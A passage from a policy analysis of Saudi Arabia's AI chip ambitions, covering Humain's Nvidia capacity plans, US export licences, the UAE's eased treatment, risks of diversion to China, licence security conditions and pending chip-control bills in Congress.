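The best-documented installation in the kingdom may be the KAUST supercomputer rather than one of Humain's, because the university published the exact number of Nvidia chips in the machine.

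### The October 2026 plan

On 22 October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia capacity, which it estimated at 27,000 GPUs. The project has two phases, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), citing The National, an Emirati newspaper. Installation of about 6,000 B300s, drawing 14 MW, was to start before the end of the year. About 21,000 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, would follow in mid-2027 and draw 70 MW, but that phase still depended on final agreements.

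An unnamed American customer is to use 50 MW of the 84 MW second phase. This leaves 34 MW for Humain's own cloud, close to the 35 MW it had already planned. Much of the October announcement may therefore restate an existing target. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier goals.

The plan averages about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU (84 MW ÷ 27,000). At that rate, the largest of those goals, 600,000 GPUs, would require nearly 1,900 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The average is 2.3 kilowatts for the B300s and 3.3 for the Rubin chips, so a reasonable range is 1,400 to 2,000 MW. According to the newsletter, Humain aims for up to 1,900 MW of capacity by 2030, well after the three-year period given for the 600,000 chips. The two plans are compatible only if a large share of the chips go to sites that other companies own, or arrive late.

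The same arithmetic casts doubt on the May 2025 plan. At these rates, 500 MW would run between 150,000 and 215,000 GPUs, which is at or below the very bottom of "several hundred thousand".

The October plan also seems to need a larger licence than Humain is known to have. The 18,000 GB300s, 6,000 B300s and 21,000 Rubin GPUs total 45,000 chips, well over the 35,000 in the licence, even if each Rubin counts as only one GB300, though Nvidia rates it at more than twice the GB300's 4-bit performance. The American customer might obtain its own licence for the 50 MW, and some of the B300s could replace GB300s that Humain no longer intends to buy. But if Humain carries out both plans in full, it will probably need further approval from the Commerce Department before mid-2027.

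### Easier terms for the UAE

Some buyers in the neighbouring UAE no longer face the same problem. On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to the UAE government and a short list of approved companies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), approves G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence but can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

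Saudi Arabia has no equivalent to the UAE's status. No other Middle Eastern country had that status when the rule came out, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 but still enforces the licence requirement for that group, which includes Saudi Arabia.

Amazon and xAI can now bring Nvidia chips into Abu Dhabi without a licence, but they need one for the Riyadh zone and the 500 MW site they announced with Humain. This could lead Humain's partners to build in the UAE first if their supply of chips is limited.

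BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the US war against Iran, its status as a major defence partner, its export control system and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia had also offered hundreds of billions of dollars, so money alone does not seem to have been enough. Semafor reported that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years.

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), expects the rule to be the template if Washington extends comparable treatment to other Gulf states. A Saudi version on the same terms would help Humain only if BIS approved it by name, because the UAE government's exemption does not extend to state-owned corporations. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and G42 will have to apply again if it has not become a US company by then. BIS has not defined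 what becoming a US company would involve, and it is hard to see how Humain could do so, since the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns it and the crown prince chairs it.

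## The risk that China benefits, and the security conditions attached

Critics of the Gulf chip deals, including some inside the Trump administration, argue that American chips sold to Saudi Arabia could help China. Someone could smuggle or resell the chips, a Chinese company could use them remotely, or Chinese researchers could work with them in the kingdom, and each risk calls for a different safeguard. Martin Chorzempa, a China expert at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, raised all three possibilities in DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025).

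### Physical diversion

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is at the centre of the American debate about chip smuggling. It bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and investigators are examining whether it diverted some of them to China. Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers, no experience of running data centres and very little money, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Megaspeed then won a large commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and raised billions of dollars. It could buy its chips without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company.

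Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

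The written statement does not mention Saudi Arabia, but this is weak reassurance because Humain received its first Nvidia shipment less than a year before the hearing. Huang's admission also undercuts Sacks's claim to his hosts in Riyadh in May 2025 that there had been a great deal of misunderstanding about diversion.

Megaspeed's method would be harder to copy in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia was on the 2023 list of countries to which chip exports needed a US licence, but Singapore was not, so no US official had to examine the buyer there. The largest Saudi buyer is also a state company with a few big sites.

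Sacks has also argued, reasonably, that large server racks are easy to count. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, so the 35,000 in Humain's licence would fill fewer than 490 racks. A small team could check that many in a few days if it could visit at short notice and confirm that the racks still held the original chips.

### Remote access

Counting racks would not detect a Chinese company renting the chips over the internet. Until November 2026, US rules largely did not restrict such rentals, which McGuire calls a major loophole.

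The Saudi evidence shows that China has an opportunity to benefit. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips and telecoms equipment, and Alibaba had both opened cloud businesses in the kingdom by 2023, so potential Chinese customers were already there. Humain aims to process 7 per cent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Saudi Arabia accounts for only about 1 per cent of the world economy, so Humain would have to find most of its customers abroad.

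The risk depends partly on who runs the data centre. AWS plans to operate the cloud services in its Riyadh zone, so an American company would presumably vet the customers there. Humain is to run its own Nvidia sites, and Chavez judged that this gave the host country more autonomy than any of the other three Gulf projects in the study. US officials would need access to Humain's records to find out who was using those chips.

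The November 2026 rule on remote access narrows the gap. It sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for computing provided to Chinese companies. That equals about 200 GB300s, or less than 0.6 per cent of what Humain's licence allows. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 200 GB300s would take about 16 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing for a modest service, but not enough at one site to train a leading model.

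The rule's weak point is that it depends on what the exporter knows. Four days before Nvidia certified Megaspeed, its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company. A Chinese customer in Riyadh could use a similar change of ownership to hide its ties to China.

### Chinese staff and partners

The most detailed evidence of Chinese involvement in Saudi AI comes from KAUST, the state university that later hired lobbyists over its supercomputer. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician there, launched an Arabic-focused language model called AceGPT with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Some of his colleagues feared that ties to China would keep the university from getting the American chips for Shaheen III, the supercomputer it had on order, according to the Financial Times report *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about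 access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023).

Those ties went well beyond one project. Twenty per cent of KAUST's students, 34 per cent of its postdoctoral researchers and 9 per cent of its faculty were Chinese. Its president at the time, Tony Chan, had signed agreements with Shenzhen universities on shared research and exchanges of people. A staff member told the newspaper that Chinese universities offered cheaper interns and students for routine work, including testing GPUs.

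KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer, Shaheen II. Shaheen III had been ordered but had not yet arrived. The university said that only its own system administrator and teams from the manufacturer, HPE, had physical and system-software access to the new machine. A researcher can run a program on a supercomputer without either kind of access. KAUST said it also controlled access for running programs, and described the controls only as strict and internationally compliant.

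The KAUST reporting therefore shows an opportunity but no breach. It is also three years old, and the university has since changed its president. The main thing China could gain this way is experience. Chorzempa asked whether China's best AI researchers, who lack chips at home and may not be able to enter the United States, could get access to chips by working in the Middle East. Counting racks and checking customers would not stop a Chinese engineer from learning to run a large cluster in Riyadh and then returning to China.

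Saudi investment has created another tie to China. In May 2024 Prosperity7, part of the venture capital arm of the state oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, according to Al-Monitor's *US reportedly slows AI chip exports to Mideast*, which cited the Financial Times. Prosperity7 was a minority investor, and there is no indication that the deal included access to chips.

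### What Saudi bodies promised

Saudi organisations were offering to give up Chinese ties well before Humain existed. In May 2024 the chief executive of Alat, a state-backed technology fund, said it would divest from China if the United States asked. The Zhipu investment became public the same month, so different parts of the Saudi state were taking different approaches to China.

KAUST's new president, Edward Byrne, made a similar promise that October. He signalled that the university would put US technology first and cut its ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. A month earlier, the Saudi Data and AI Authority had announced a deal for 5,000 Nvidia chips, which still needed US approval.

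Neither promise obliged anyone to cut ties until Washington objected. Amin, Humain's chief executive, went further in October 2025, telling Bloomberg that he would "never" buy from Huawei. But that pledge would not stop Humain from buying equipment from other Chinese suppliers, hiring Chinese engineers or renting chips to Chinese customers. Humain gave US officials other guarantees, some of which may cover these gaps.

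### What the United States required

The U.S. Department of Commerce has published very little about the terms of Humain's licence. It made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. At the time of the announcement, BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were unsettled. The White House was no more specific about the AI memorandum the two countries signed that week. Its fact sheet, quoted in AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, presented the agreement as "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

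Two unofficial accounts mention further conditions. Chavez, writing a month before the approval, expected the licence to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logging and give the US inspection rights. Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine, reported afterwards that Washington had prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres, and that the two governments had discussed where Humain would keep the chips, who could use them and how the United States would oversee them. The magazine named no source for these terms. It also put the approved purchase at nearly 18,000 chips, about half the official figure, so it may have confused Humain's first order with the total approved under the licence.

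| Term | Status | Route it would help to block |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting requirements | Official, without details | Not stated |
| Monitoring by BIS | Official, without details | Diversion, and remote access if BIS checks customers |
| No Chinese equipment | Reported by Al Majalla, expected by Chavez | Unauthorised remote access through the network |
| No Chinese personnel | Expected by Chavez | Chinese staff |
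| Limits on who uses the chips, and for what | Reported by Al Majalla | Remote access and Chinese staff |
| US inspections | Expected by Chavez; Al Majalla reported talks on US oversight | Diversion |
| Logs of use | Expected by Chavez | Remote access |
| No purchases from Huawei | Humain's own pledge | Unauthorised remote access through the network |

If the licence contains all these terms, it addresses every route. The evidence for the ban on Chinese personnel is the weakest, because it consists of one forecast made before the approval. American oversight may also be limited. According to Al Majalla, Saudi Arabia accepted safeguards but rejected any arrangement that compromised its technological sovereignty.

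Mohammed Soliman, who supports the deals, has also called for more openness. In a Middle East Institute memo of January 2026, he described the published wording as a "vague mandate" and urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements. He mainly wanted certainty for investors, but publication would also let outsiders judge whether the terms cover remote access.

### Whether the conditions are enough

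Even well-designed security conditions need to be enforced. Chavez argued that licence conditions give Washington only a limited view of how a foreign operator runs its systems, and that no US agency had overall responsibility for monitoring such projects. The government can revoke a licence, but doing so is politically difficult and comes after the damage is done. Chavez also warned of "drift", in which an operator adds chips, power and buildings in small steps until the site is far larger than the one officials reviewed. This is a realistic concern for Humain, whose plans are many times larger than its known licence allows.

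Under a 2024 agreement, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 set up a joint compliance committee, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. In October 2025, Chavez found no public equivalent for Humain's projects. The US-Saudi agreements signed the following month may include similar safeguards, but their detailed terms are not public.

Sacks defended the deals in May 2025, writing, "If we reject them, we will drive them into China's arms," according to DW. The Zhipu investment gives his argument some support. A person close to Prosperity7 said at the time that the Saudis did not want Silicon Valley to dominate the AI industry.

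The Saudi pledges suggest that Chinese chips are not a good substitute for Nvidia's, since Alat, KAUST and Humain would hardly have offered to give up Chinese partners or suppliers if they were. Chinese companies also still want enormous numbers of American chips, so it is doubtful that China could soon supply Humain on the scale Humain plans. Sacks has a reasonable argument against an outright refusal, but a much weaker one against strict conditions, since Saudi organisations had shown that they would accept some. Chavez similarly preferred the partnerships to leaving the market to China, but saw leakage as a risk that Washington must manage in any overseas project.

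### American chip sales to China

The United States has approved large chip sales to China itself. BIS cleared 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, some of which the Pentagon believed had links to the Chinese military, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). That figure counts approvals, not deliveries. Over six months from December 2025, American companies had sought permission to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

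BIS approved about 25 times as many chips for China as for Humain. The difference in computing power is smaller, because Washington allows some H200s into China but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total 13.9 billion TPP, between six and seven times Humain's full licence. The total would be lower if many were weaker models.

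The approvals of H200 sales to China make some of the Gulf conditions harder to defend. A Chinese company has less reason to smuggle an H200 out of Riyadh if it can buy one legally, and US officials cannot easily object to Saudi Arabia's Chinese partners if US companies are allowed to supply them. But China cannot legally buy the GB300, which has nearly four times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200. The US government also knows the buyer and the quantity in a licensed sale, and it can refuse the next application. Chips diverted from Saudi Arabia would add to whatever it had approved.

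### New controls before Congress

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version of the annual defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By November it was one of three chip measures under consideration for the final bill, and lawmakers and advocates thought the revelations about Huang had improved the measures' chances (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported that this was the last approval they needed to join the package. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the bill, but McGuire expected it to do so by the end of the year.

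The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which could add a statutory restriction to the November rule that Humain's suppliers already face. The act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If that power extends beyond China and other countries of concern, Humain's next large licence could face a political fight.

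The Chip Security Act would apply to Saudi Arabia more directly, because it covers advanced chips shipped to any foreign country. The Commerce Department would have to require a way to verify that buyers had not diverted the chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March let the department choose among several methods, including location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objected to this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, arguing that an operator could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random. The objection is sound and applies equally to any inspections under Humain's licence.

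That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final bill keeps that deadline and becomes law this month, Humain could receive its first Vera Rubin chips, planned for mid-2027, before the requirement takes effect.

Nvidia may act sooner, having announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Humain's cloud business seems to fall into that category. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had already told Hancock that Nvidia would probably pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks in the Gulf. Tracking would make diversion easier to detect, but it would not identify which customer is using a chip if it only records the chip's location.
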